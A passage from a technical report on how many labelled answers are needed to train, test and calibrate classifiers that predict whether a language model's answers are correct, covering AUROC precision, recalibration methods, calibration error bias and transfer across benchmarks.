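Choosing which answers to label by their entropy need not bias the classifier if mean entropy is one of its features and the logistic regression describes the true relationship well. The choice changes how often each entropy value occurs in the training data, but not the share of correct answers at that value. If the regression describes the relationship badly, it will fit best at the entropy values where the developer labelled the most answers. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this,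 but loses some of the benefit of choosing by entropy.

The test set should always be a random sample of answers. On a test set of only high-entropy answers, a classifier will usually have a lower AUROC than it will in use, because those answers differ less in entropy.

In active learning, the developer trains a first classifier, labels the answers whose predicted probability of being correct is closest to 0.5, and repeats the process. None of the learning curves described above compares this with random selection, so its benefit for correctness classifiers is unknown. Early on, a classifier trained on 50 answers may also be a poor guide to which answers are informative.

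Another way to save labels is to train a model to predict uncertainty, which can be measured without human labels. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) describes a model that uses the token entropies and probabilities of one answer to predict how uncertain the language model would appear over several generations. Its performance was stable after training on 10% to 20% of the data set. But a model trained to predict uncertainty may not separate correct from incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues found that classifiers of hidden activations failed to do so on TruthfulQA when trained to predict uncertainty, but succeeded when trained on correctness labels.

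### How precisely a test measures AUROC

A developer also needs labels to find out how well the classifier works. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, gave a formula for the uncertainty of a measured AUROC. If A is the AUROC, and the test set has c correct and i incorrect answers, the standard error is

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (c − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (i − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (c × i) )

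where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.640. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the sum in square brackets is

0.16 + 49 × 0.027 + 49 × 0.071 = 4.95

Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.045.

| Correct test answers | Incorrect test answers | 95% range around an AUROC of 0.80 |
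|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | ±0.09 |
| 150 | 150 | ±0.05 |
| 500 | 500 | ±0.03 |

The rarer label limits precision here too. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 500 test answers contain about 25 errors. The formula gives ±0.07 or ±0.11, depending on which label it treats as positive, because it assumes a differently shaped score distribution for each label. Either way, these 500 answers give about the same precision as 100 split evenly between correct and incorrect.

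Many published differences are smaller than these ranges. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of classifiers that estimate a model's uncertainty, used about 1,000 labelled answers from each of seven data sets and kept 20% of each set, or about 200 answers, for testing. With 200 test answers, the range around an AUROC of 0.80 is at least ±0.06, even if half of the answers are wrong. On the 200 Bash tasks above, the gain of 0.065 for Qwen 7B could easily be due to chance, but the gain of 0.216 for DeepSeek is much harder to explain by chance.

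Comparing two scores on the same answers is more precise than these ranges suggest, because an unusually easy or hard test set tends to move both AUROCs in the same direction. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the range for their difference is ±0.055 with 50 answers for each label and about ±0.02 with 500. WEPR's gains over mean entropy were between 0.044 and 0.087, so a developer needs several hundred test answers for each label to be reasonably sure whether training has helped.

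A developer with a limited budget has to divide the labels between training and testing, and cross-validation makes better use of them than a single split. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the questions into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been tested. With 1,000 labels and a model that is wrong 25% of the time, a single 80/20 split leaves 50 errors for testing and a margin of error of ±0.06 to ±0.08. Five-fold cross-validation trains on the same number of answers each time but tests on all 250 errors, which reduces the margin to between ±0.03 and ±0.04.

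## How many labelled answers are needed before the probabilities can be trusted?

A few hundred labelled answers are enough to turn a score into a roughly reliable probability if a simple curve describes how accuracy rises with the score. A developer can avoid assuming such a curve by measuring accuracy separately in ten score ranges, but this takes about 2,500 labelled answers. In both cases, these are in addition to the labels used to train the classifier to rank answers, unless the developer reuses labels through cross-validation.

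### Why trained scores are often wrong as probabilities

A logistic regression trained on few labels learns weights that are too large, which pushes its predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The probabilities need little correction when the model has plenty of labels and the right features.

The shrinkage factor S in Riley and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much overfitting distorts the probabilities. The table assumes 30 features, an AUROC of 0.80 and a target model that is right 75% of the time. The last column multiplies each score's distance from 75% by S, with distance measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

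| Training labels | S | True chance behind a score of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 1,140 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

With 200 labels, an answer that the classifier marks as probably wrong is close to a coin toss.

Other classifiers distort probabilities differently. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that boosted trees push probabilities away from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, pushes them towards 0 and 1. Random forests seldom give a score near either end, according to *Probability calibration* in the scikit-learn user guide, because a forest can output 1 only if every tree does. After recalibration, random forests were among the methods with the best probabilities in Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's experiments.

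The labels for recalibration should come from answers that the classifier did not train on, because its scores are more accurate on its training answers than on new ones. A developer with few labels can use cross-validation here too. Each answer gets its score from a classifier trained on the other groups of questions, and the developer then fits the recalibration to all of these scores.

### Four ways to recalibrate a score

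| Method | What it fits | Free parameters | What goes wrong with few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number that stretches or squeezes the log-odds | 1 | Little noise, but it cannot correct scores that are all too high |
| Platt scaling | A sigmoid curve | 2 | The curve can become too steep |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down | As many as the data support | It gives 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale |
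| Histogram binning | A separate accuracy for each group of scores | One per group | Each group's accuracy is very noisy |

Platt scaling turns a score s into the probability σ(a × s + b), with a and b fitted to labelled answers. The score can be a classifier's log-odds or an untrained score such as mean entropy. For example, if a is −3 and b is 3, an answer with a mean entropy of 0.65 bits has a 74% predicted chance of being correct, and an answer with 1.5 bits has an 18% chance.

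Temperature scaling is the special case σ(s / T), where s is the log-odds. It has no constant term, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and a score above 0.5 can never fall below it.

The methods give different results for classifier A from the first section, which scored five correct answers at 0.95 and five incorrect ones at 0.85. The best temperature lowers these scores to 0.65 and 0.59, so every incorrect answer still gets a better than even chance of being correct. A sigmoid can separate the two groups, but because they don't overlap, the best fit is infinitely steep and pushes the scores to 1 and 0.

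Ten labels are too few to justify that much certainty. The original version of Platt scaling therefore replaces the label 1 with (c + 1)/(c + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(i + 2), where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. With this change, Classifier A's scores become 0.86 and 0.14.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score and, wherever the labels go down, replaces the neighbouring values with their average. If the labels from the lowest score to the highest are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can therefore fit any rising curve, including ones a sigmoid cannot match.

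With few labels, isotonic regression gives too many high-scoring answers a probability of exactly 1. It assigns that probability to every answer that scores above the highest-scoring error. If 95% of the highest-scoring answers are correct, an average of 19 correct answers rank above the first error, however many labels the developer has. Those 19 are the top 2% of 1,000 labelled answers, but almost the top fifth of 100. With 100 labels, the method would therefore assign a probability of 1 to almost a fifth of all new answers, although one in twenty of them is wrong. A common rule of thumb is to use isotonic regression only with about 1,000 labels or more.

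Histogram binning sorts answers into bins by score. It estimates the probability that a new answer is correct as the share of labelled answers in the same bin that were correct. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers. Equal widths can leave some bins almost empty. Under the assumptions of the table above, if the scores are well calibrated, only about 4 of 1,000 answers score below 0.1, while about 295 score above 0.9. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves a guarantee for binning that depends on the bin with the fewest labelled answers, which is a good reason to put equal numbers of answers in the bins.

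Platt and temperature scaling leave the AUROC unchanged, as long as the fitted slope has the right sign. Isotonic regression and histogram binning create ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

### Labels for ten bins and labels for one curve

If the true accuracy in a bin is p and the bin holds n labelled answers, the measured accuracy falls within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the true value 95% of the time. For an accuracy of 0.8 and a margin of ±0.05, n is 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05², or 246. Ten equally filled bins therefore take about 2,460 labels.

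The number of labelled answers each bin needs depends on its accuracy and the margin of error. At an accuracy of 0.5, a margin of ±0.05 takes about 384 answers. At 0.95 it takes only 73, but that margin is hardly useful because the error rate could be anywhere from about 0 to 10%. Narrowing it to ±0.02 takes about 460. At an accuracy of 0.8, a margin of ±0.1 takes only 62.

The 95% also applies to each bin separately, so the chance that all ten bins fall within their margins is about 60%. To raise that to 95%, the developer needs about 500 answers per bin, or 5,000 in total.

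Platt scaling needs fewer labels than binning because it uses every label to estimate the same two numbers. The next table compares the two methods using the bell-curve model from the last section, for a target model that is right 75% of the time and a score with an AUROC of 0.80. The binning columns assume ten bins with the same number of answers in each.

| Labels | Binning, accuracy 0.8 | Platt scaling, accuracy 0.8 | Binning, accuracy 0.5 | Platt scaling, accuracy 0.5 |
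|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.18 | ±0.07 | ±0.22 | ±0.12 |
| 500 | ±0.11 | ±0.04 | ±0.14 | ±0.07 |
| 1,000 | ±0.08 | ±0.03 | ±0.10 | ±0.05 |
| 2,460 | ±0.05 | ±0.02 | ±0.06 | ±0.03 |

To estimate probabilities to within ±0.05, Platt scaling needs about 340 labelled answers where accuracy is 0.8 and about 1,100 where it is 0.5. It needs more labels around 0.5 because correctness varies most there and this model gives scores in that range to relatively few answers.

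These margins cover only random error. If accuracy does not follow a sigmoid, Platt scaling keeps some error no matter how many labels the developer adds. With enough labels, binning can estimate the average accuracy in each bin as closely as needed, but it gives every answer in a bin the same probability.

Theoretical results are consistent with this. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that the number of labels needed to reach a calibration error of ε is proportional to 1/ε² for scaling methods, provided some curve in the chosen family can reach that error, and to B/ε² for histogram binning with B bins. Halving the error takes four times as many labels with either method.

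Kumar and colleagues also propose a combination, the scaling-binning calibrator:

1. Fit a curve, such as a sigmoid, to labelled answers.
2. Divide the fitted probabilities into equally filled bins.
3. Replace each fitted probability by the average fitted probability in its bin.

Fitted probabilities within a bin vary much less than labels, which are all 0 or 1, so the average of the probabilities is more precise. The number of labels the method needs grows roughly as 1/ε² + B. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 1,000 examples for recalibration and 100 bins per class, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. Only the first step uses labels, so a developer with many unlabelled answers can use them for the other two.

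### What guarantees for binning cost

The figure of 246 labels per bin comes from a standard approximation. Statisticians have also proved guarantees that hold for any distribution of scores and labels, as long as the labelled answers and the new ones come from the same source. These guarantees can require far more data than developers need in practice.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculated how many labels an earlier guarantee requires for ten bins. It takes about 17,500 to ensure, with at least 90% probability, that the stated probability is within 0.1 of the true accuracy. For the same margin and confidence, the simple approximation gives about 68 labels per bin, or 680 in total, even at an accuracy of 0.5, where it requires the most.

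Part of the difference arises because the earlier method splits its labelled data, using one part to place the boundaries between bins and another to measure the accuracy in each bin. The original form of histogram binning uses all the data for both. Gupta and Ramdas prove guarantees for this form too, by showing that once the boundaries are known, the answers inside a bin behave like a fresh random sample from it.

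In a comparison on credit default data with 1,000 labelled cases, the stated probability was within 0.05 of the observed frequency for about 79% of test cases when all the data was used twice, and for about 63% when the data was split. The simple approximation gives almost the same results. For a bin with an accuracy of 0.8, it predicts 79% with 100 labels and 62% with 50. Developers can therefore plan with the approximation and are better off not splitting their labels in this way.

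### Why a small test set makes calibration look worse

Suppose a developer tests a perfectly calibrated classifier on 100 answers, split evenly into ten bins. In a bin with a score of 0.8, chance alone will often produce seven or nine correct answers instead of eight, a gap of 0.1. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and the result is above zero although the true error is zero.

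If all ten bins have an accuracy near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average ECE of about 0.10 with 100 test answers, 0.07 with 200, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. A classifier whose scores are off by 0.05 in every bin would get about 0.08 with 200 test answers, so a developer cannot tell which of the two is better from a test set of that size.

Kumar and colleagues analyse the squared version of the error, where each bin adds a bias of about 1/n for n test answers, so that B bins add about B/n. They recommend a correction from meteorology, which subtracts the expected effect of chance from each bin's squared gap:

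(score − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (answers in the bin − 1)

If a bin has a score of 0.8 and 15 of its 20 answers are correct, the squared gap between score and accuracy is 0.0025. Subtracting the correction of 0.0099 leaves a contribution of −0.0074. Because contributions can be negative, chance errors in different bins can cancel. With this correction, the number of test answers needed to measure the error grows with √B instead of B, where B is the number of bins.

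Binning can also hide error. If a classifier is too confident in half of a bin and too cautious in the other half, the errors cancel and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error is never higher than the true calibration error, and they construct cases where the true error is at least 0.49 but the binned error is zero. They also recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling on 20,000 images and measured its error on another 25,000. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

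Using more bins reveals more of the hidden error but adds more noise, so no number of bins works well for a developer with only a few hundred test answers. This problem affects Platt scaling, temperature scaling and any other method with a continuous range of outputs. Methods with a fixed set of outputs, such as histogram binning and the scaling-binning calibrator, avoid the hidden error because they give every answer in a bin the same probability.

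A simulation can show whether a measured ECE could be due to chance alone. The developer treats the classifier's scores on the test set as true probabilities, draws random labels from them, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated ones, the test gives no evidence of miscalibration. However, a small test set may not be enough to detect miscalibration even if it exists.

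### How many answers the Calibrated Entropy Score needs

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) compares a new answer's entropies with F, the distribution of token entropies in correct answers. Villani and colleagues prove that if a developer estimates F from L correct answers, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more anywhere is at most

2 exp(−2Lε²)

To know F within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the developer needs L = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 correct answers. At the median error rate in the experiments, 27%, the developer would need to label about 1,010 answers to get that many correct ones.

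The bound counts each answer as if it had a single token. Villani and colleagues also give a sharper version that counts every token. If all tokens were independent draws from F, 738 tokens would be enough, or about 15 answers of 50 tokens each. Whether a developer needs 15 answers or 738 depends on how similar the tokens within an answer are.

Villani and colleagues tested whether token entropies are independent by measuring the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's in 18,705 generated answers. The median correlation was 0.061. In 15.8% of answers the correlation was stronger than 0.3 in either direction, and about a fifth of answers showed more correlation than chance would explain. By their formula, a correlation of 0.061 makes the tokens about 11% less informative, which raises the number of labelled answers needed from 15 to 17. A correlation of 0.3 would raise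 it to 28.

This test misses a more serious kind of dependence. Some questions may produce high entropy throughout the answer and others low entropy. The usual formula for the correlation between neighbouring tokens subtracts each answer's mean, which removes this difference between answers. The 750 tokens in fifteen answers could therefore amount to only fifteen independent observations.

Under the survey formula from the last section, the requirement rises from 15 answers to 87 if such differences give two tokens from the same answer a correlation of 0.1, and to 232 if the correlation is 0.3. Nobody has published this correlation for token entropies, so 738 answers is a sensible cautious figure, and 15 is almost certainly too low.

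Knowing F to within 0.05 also does not guarantee that CES is within 0.05. Villani and colleagues prove that if the error in F is at most ε, the error in CES is at most √(2ε), which is 0.32 here. If both values of F in the CES formula are at least 0.5, the bound falls to 0.20. Under that condition, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 in CES would take about 11,800 correct answers. These are worst-case bounds, so the real error is probably much smaller.

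To turn CES into a probability that an answer is correct, the developer still has to recalibrate it like any other score, using both correct and incorrect answers.

### Better ranking without better calibration

Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that better ranking leads to better calibration, but the calibration results for their random forest provide little support for this.

Each cell below gives the ECE of maximum entropy, then of mean entropy, then of the forest.

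| Task | Gemma-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.066, 0.115, 0.075 | 0.048, 0.146, 0.087 | 0.046, 0.081, 0.087 |
| CoQA | 0.112, 0.064, 0.129 | 0.105, 0.073, 0.071 | 0.071, 0.033, 0.110 |
| Translation | 0.234, 0.197, 0.063 | 0.065, 0.269, 0.090 | 0.051, 0.142, 0.201 |

Liu and colleagues tested six untrained scores, including two that do not come from a single answer's token probabilities. The forest had a higher ECE than the best of the six in eight of nine cases. The exception was Gemma-7B on translation, where the forest's ECE was 0.063 and the best untrained score's was 0.072.

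That count is biased against the forest, because one can pick the best of six scores only after seeing the results. The forest's ECE was higher than that of maximum entropy in seven cases, mean entropy in four, and the highest negative log-probability of any token in none. A developer who had to choose one formula in advance could therefore have got a higher or lower ECE than the forest's.

Some of the Brier scores that Liu and colleagues report are also higher than their method should produce. They say the results were calculated after histogram binning with 20 bins of equal width, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy in its bin. With enough labels from similar questions, the Brier score should then not be much above 0.25, the value for answering 0.5 every time. The forest's Brier score was above 0.25 in seven of nine cases, and one untrained score had a Brier score of 0.505.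 Either the binning worked badly on new answers, or the figures partly reflect how the original scores were spread between 0 and 1.

The results are therefore weak evidence about which score is best calibrated, but they show that a gain in AUROC is a poor guide to ECE. For LLaMA3-8B on CoQA, the forest had a higher AUROC than mean entropy (0.737 versus 0.699), but its ECE was more than three times as high.

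Liu and colleagues chose histogram binning because Platt and temperature scaling compressed all the scores into a narrow range, such as 0.2 to 0.6. A narrow range is expected when a score barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones, because calibrated probabilities then have to stay close to the average accuracy. For a score with an AUROC above 0.8, however, such a narrow range suggests that the scaling curve fit the data poorly.

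### Calibrating with few or no new labels

Developers often have labels for old tasks but not for a new one. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024), an early method for this situation, trains a small network on the labelled tasks. The network then predicts a suitable temperature for the new task from the language model's internal features on unlabelled questions.

The label-free version of CES, from 2026, does not need labelled tasks either. The same CES score can correspond to very different chances of being correct, although all scores run from 0 to 1 and Villani and colleagues describe them as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold. In their experiments, the share of wrong answers ranged from 4% to 78%. A score that is equally common among correct and incorrect answers would mean a 96% chance of being correct at the lowest error rate and a 22% chance at the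 highest.

No method can calibrate probabilities for a new task without labelled answers from that task unless it makes an extra assumption. Two tasks can produce identical scores even though the model is right 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other. *Thermometer* assumes that new tasks resemble the labelled ones in how internal features relate to the right temperature. The developer needs labels from the new task to check this.

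Labelling 62 random answers from the new task is enough to show that a classifier is badly overconfident, because it measures an average accuracy near 0.8 to within ±0.1. Kumar and colleagues point out that recalibrating on a small labelled set from the new task is practical because the simplest methods adjust only a few numbers.

With very few labels, the developer can keep the slope of an earlier Platt curve and refit only the constant b, which moves all the scores up or down together. Under the bell-curve model above, 100 labels then give a margin of ±0.05 at a score of 0.9, compared with ±0.07 when refitting both the slope and b. At a score of 0.8, the margins are ±0.08 and ±0.09. Refitting only b is worthwhile only if the old slope still suits the new task, and with a few hundred labels it is safer to refit both.

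## Does a classifier trained on some questions work on others?

A classifier trained on one set of questions usually ranks answers to similar questions almost as well as answers to the original set. On less similar questions it can lose much of its advantage over untrained scores, and in the worst cases it does little better than guessing. Labelling a wider range of questions reduces this loss more than labelling extra questions of the same kind, at least when the aim is to estimate a model's accuracy on a new task. Each comparison below keeps the target model fixed and changes only the questions.

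### What can change with the questions

A correctness classifier learns how often answers with given features are correct in its training data, but that rate can differ for new questions. Suppose a classifier is trained on trivia questions, where the model's low-entropy answers are right 90% of the time and its high-entropy answers 50% of the time. If the rates for medical questions are 70% and 30%, the classifier still ranks low-entropy answers higher, as it should, but its probabilities are 20 percentage points too high. If the rates are 60% and 70%, its ranking is wrong too.

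AUROC can be lower on new questions even if neither of these things has happened, because correct and incorrect answers to those questions may have similar entropies. In that case, even a classifier trained on the new questions would do badly, so training one is the best control. An untrained score is a weaker control. It learned nothing from the old questions, so training on them can't explain a fall in its AUROC.

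Untrained scores work much better on some question sets than on others. For Llama-3-8B, Villani and colleagues measured an AUROC for mean entropy of 0.57 on NQ-Open (factual questions) and 0.78 on SVAMP (simple word problems). Which sets entropy works well on also depends on the model. NQ-Open was the hardest of their eight sets for Llama-3-8B, but GPT-4o-mini had its second-highest AUROC there, at 0.70.

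### From TriviaQA to WebQuestions

Moslonka and colleagues trained WEPR on answers to TriviaQA and tested it on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions drawn from Google's search suggestions. Each cell below gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, then on WebQuestions.

| Target model | Mean entropy | WEPR | WEPR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.746 → 0.625 | 0.820 → 0.648 | 0.074 → 0.023 |
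| Falcon-3 10B | 0.754 → 0.682 | 0.841 → 0.732 | 0.087 → 0.050 |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 0.782 → 0.652 | 0.854 → 0.666 | 0.072 → 0.014 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 → 0.654 | 0.858 → 0.726 | 0.044 → 0.072 |

WEPR's AUROC fell by 0.150 on average. The AUROC of mean entropy, which involves no training, fell by 0.121, about four fifths as much. SelfCheckGPT also uses no labels, and its AUROC fell for all four models. WebQuestions is evidently a harder set for uncertainty scores in general.

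The other 0.03 is a rough estimate of what WEPR lost through transfer. It assumes that training on WebQuestions would have improved results there as much as training on TriviaQA did on TriviaQA. The published results can't be used to check this, because Moslonka and colleagues did not train a classifier on WebQuestions. The average also covers large differences between models. WEPR lost most of its lead over mean entropy on Phi-4 but extended it on Ministral. It still beat mean entropy on every model, so a developer with only TriviaQA labels would have done slightly better using WEPR.

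### Missing pages in a financial report

The same classifier also had some success at a different task, detecting when a model had answered without the document it needed. Many companies use a search program to find relevant pages and give them to the model with the question. If the search fails, the model may make up an answer.

Moslonka and colleagues tested WEPR and HalluDetect, two classifiers trained on TriviaQA, with 50 questions they wrote about one 81-page annual report. Four models answered the questions with and without the page that held the answer, and the classifiers had to tell the two groups of answers apart. WEPR beat mean entropy for all four models, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.94, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for mean entropy. HalluDetect did worse than mean entropy for Phi-4.

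This test was small, with only 50 answers in each group. At that size, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a margin of error of ±0.05 to ±0.08, and WEPR's lead over mean entropy was only 0.02 to 0.09. Comparing two methods on the same answers is more precise than that margin suggests. However, all the questions come from a single report, so the results may not hold for other companies or other kinds of document.

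The labels in this test also recorded whether the model had the page, not whether its answer was right. A model can misread a page it has, or say that it can't answer without one. The high AUROCs therefore show that the token probabilities differ clearly when the page is missing, but not that WEPR can find incorrect figures in a financial summary.

### Small losses on nearby tasks

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran transfer tests that compared a random forest trained on other kinds of questions with one trained on the same kind as the test questions, a control that the WebQuestions test lacks. Both forests used the twenty probability and entropy features described earlier.

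They first split the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into groups of 40 and 17, then trained the classifier on one group and tested it on the other. The AUROC changed by at most 0.006. The transfer was easy because every question in both groups has four options and a one-letter answer.

TriviaQA and CoQA differ more. TriviaQA tests what the model remembers, while CoQA supplies a text and asks about it, and CoQA's answers vary more in length. Training the forest on one and testing it on the other lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.044, with a median drop of about 0.013.

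Even these small losses could cancel the benefit of training, because the forest's lead over the best untrained score was already small. Across both tests, the transferred forest beat that score in only six of twelve cases. A classifier that also used hidden activations lost about twice as much as the forest when transferred between TriviaQA and CoQA, but still did at least as well as the forest in all six of those cases.

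### When the new questions come with a passage

Goldshtein and colleagues found much larger losses when they tested their detector GURI and its predecessor LOS-Net, the two networks that read a whole sequence of probabilities. Of their three question sets, only Natural Questions came with a passage. The table shows average AUROCs for three open models.

| Score | Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | To or from Natural Questions |
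|---|---|---|
| Best untrained score | 0.623 | 0.591 |
| LOS-Net, trained on other questions | 0.696 | 0.530 |
| LOS-Net, trained on the same questions | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| GURI, trained on other questions | 0.733 | 0.529 |
| GURI, trained on the same questions | 0.822 | 0.788 |

Both networks lost less than 0.1 AUROC in transfers between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and they beat the untrained score in all six. In transfers to or from Natural Questions, they fell close to the level of guessing. The worst case was LOS-Net trained on Gemma's answers to Natural Questions and tested on Gemma's answers to TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.42, so it tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones, while an untrained score reached 0.67.

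This collapse happened because the networks had learned patterns that did not apply to the new questions. Harder questions cannot explain it, because the same networks did well when they were trained on the target questions. The untrained score also did better than the transferred networks, so the probabilities still contained useful information.

The passage is a likely cause. A model can copy a phrase from a passage with high confidence whether or not the phrase answers the question, which would make low entropy weaker evidence of a correct answer. The labels may also have changed meaning. Goldshtein and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference text, so a model could get credit for repeating the right words from the passage without answering the question. They caution that their experiment can't separate the effect of the passage from the effect of the questions,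 because both changed together. Testing the same questions with and without the passage would isolate the passage's effect.

The words that GURI reads probably don't explain its poor transfer, since LOS-Net receives no words and did just as badly. Including a passage doesn't always ruin transfer either, because Liu and colleagues' random forest transferred between TriviaQA and CoQA with little loss in performance. The forest may have transferred better because it was much simpler. It could use only summary features such as mean and maximum entropy, which tend to be related to correctness in the same way on many tasks, while a network with more than a million weights can learn details specific to one set of questions. But the target models, prompts and labelling rules also differed, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of classifier using the same training and test questions.

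A classifier that does poorly on a new task can improve with further training on some labelled answers from that task. In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025), Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net on one task and tested it on another, using HotpotQA, film reviews and questions about film roles. Without labels from the new task, it did not beat simple probability scores, which need no training. After they trained it further on labelled answers from the new task, for ten passes through the data that took less than a minute, it beat the best of those scores in 15 of 18 cases.

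In 16 of 18 cases, it also beat a new LOS-Net trained on the same labels for ten passes. But LOS-Net normally trains for more than 300 passes, so the new network was far from fully trained. The comparison shows that earlier training saves computing time, but not how many labels it saves.

### Estimating accuracy on unseen benchmarks

*Entropy Sentinel*, by Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, is the broadest study of transfer between tasks. They used classifiers to estimate how accurate a model is on a new kind of question. They tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in mathematics and science, ranging from elementary word problems to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The models had to work through each problem step by step and write their own answer, even when the original question was multiple choice.

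For each target model, the experiment went as follows:

1. Choose one to four of the ten benchmarks for training. There are 385 ways to do this, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried them all.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled answers to those benchmarks.
3. Apply it to the answers from each remaining benchmark and average the predicted probabilities to estimate the model's accuracy there.
4. Measure the gap between estimated and true accuracy, and average it over the remaining benchmarks.

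They repeated this with three types of classifier and four sets of features, with and without class weights and recalibration, for more than 160,000 combinations in total. The table gives the median error for five of the nine models.

| Target model | 1 training benchmark | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
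| Gemma 3 4B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Across all nine models, the median error was 0.20 to 0.27 with one training benchmark and 0.06 to 0.16 with four. An error of 0.20 means, for example, estimating an accuracy of 70% when it is really 50%. For most models in the table, adding the second benchmark reduced the error more than adding the third and fourth together. The choice of benchmarks also mattered less when more were used.

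### Easy and hard questions together

The choice of training benchmarks could matter more than their number. The next table gives the best and worst training sets of each size, with the median error across the nine models.

| Size | Best set | Error | Worst set | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OlympiadBench | 0.129 | LiveMathBench | 0.269 |
| 2 | GSM8K, OlympiadBench | 0.087 | GPQA, LiveMathBench | 0.259 |
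| 3 | GPQA, GSM8K, OlympiadBench | 0.087 | GPQA, LiveMathBench, MatSciBench | 0.216 |
| 4 | GPQA, GSM8K, MatSciBench, OlympiadBench | 0.086 | GPQA, LiveMathBench, MatSciBench, SciBench | 0.191 |

A classifier trained on GSM8K, which is easy, and OlympiadBench, which is hard, did as well as one trained on the best set of four benchmarks. It had less than half the error of one trained on the worst set of four, all of which are hard. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro explain that easy questions supply many correct answers with low entropy, while hard questions supply many incorrect answers with high entropy. A classifier trained only on hard questions has few examples of the confident, correct answers that are common on easy ones, so it has little basis for scoring them.

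The best sets in the table look good partly because they were chosen as the best of many candidates. But Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had also picked two pairs in advance as sensible choices, one of mixed difficulty (GSM8K and OlympiadBench) and one of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). The mixed pair had a lower error for all nine models, with a median of 0.08 compared with 0.12.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the advantage of mixing. First, one of the other benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, consists of altered GSM8K questions, so it is very similar to what a classifier trained on GSM8K was trained on. Second, a mixed training set would have an advantage even if entropy carried no information. Suppose the true accuracies on three new benchmarks are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A classifier that always predicted the average accuracy of its training set would have an average error of 0.37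 if that average was 0.2, but 0.27 if it was 0.5.

Entropy clearly does add information, though, because the classifiers could also rank the new benchmarks by difficulty, which is impossible if they always predict the same accuracy. The median Spearman correlation between estimated and true accuracy was about 0.94, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

The choice of training benchmarks affected the error more than the classifier's design did. Changing the benchmarks moved the median error by as much as 0.10 to 0.15, while changing the type of classifier or the features moved it by no more than 0.04. The median error was 0.14 with all seventeen features, 0.11 with the ten that describe the distribution of entropies, and 0.13 with total entropy alone.

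With the mixed pair as training data, Platt scaling on the right single feature came close to the default classifier, a random forest with ten features. The median error was 0.08 for both the forest and maximum entropy, and 0.10 for total entropy. Mean entropy (0.17) and perplexity (0.21) did much worse, so the choice of feature matters when there is only one. The forest was more dependable than maximum entropy. For Qwen3 8B, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for maximum entropy.

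Training on a wider variety of benchmarks did not help every model. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on nine benchmarks and tested on the tenth, the median error was 0.06 for Phi-3.5-Mini but 0.18 for Qwen3 8B and 0.20 for GPT-OSS. Qwen3 8B's entropies seem to be less informative. On MATH, its mean entropy had an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.88 for the smaller Qwen3 4B. For GPT-OSS, the classifier put the benchmarks in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.96, but its estimates of the level of accuracy were off. A few labels from the new benchmark could correct this.

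### A benchmark's accuracy and a single answer

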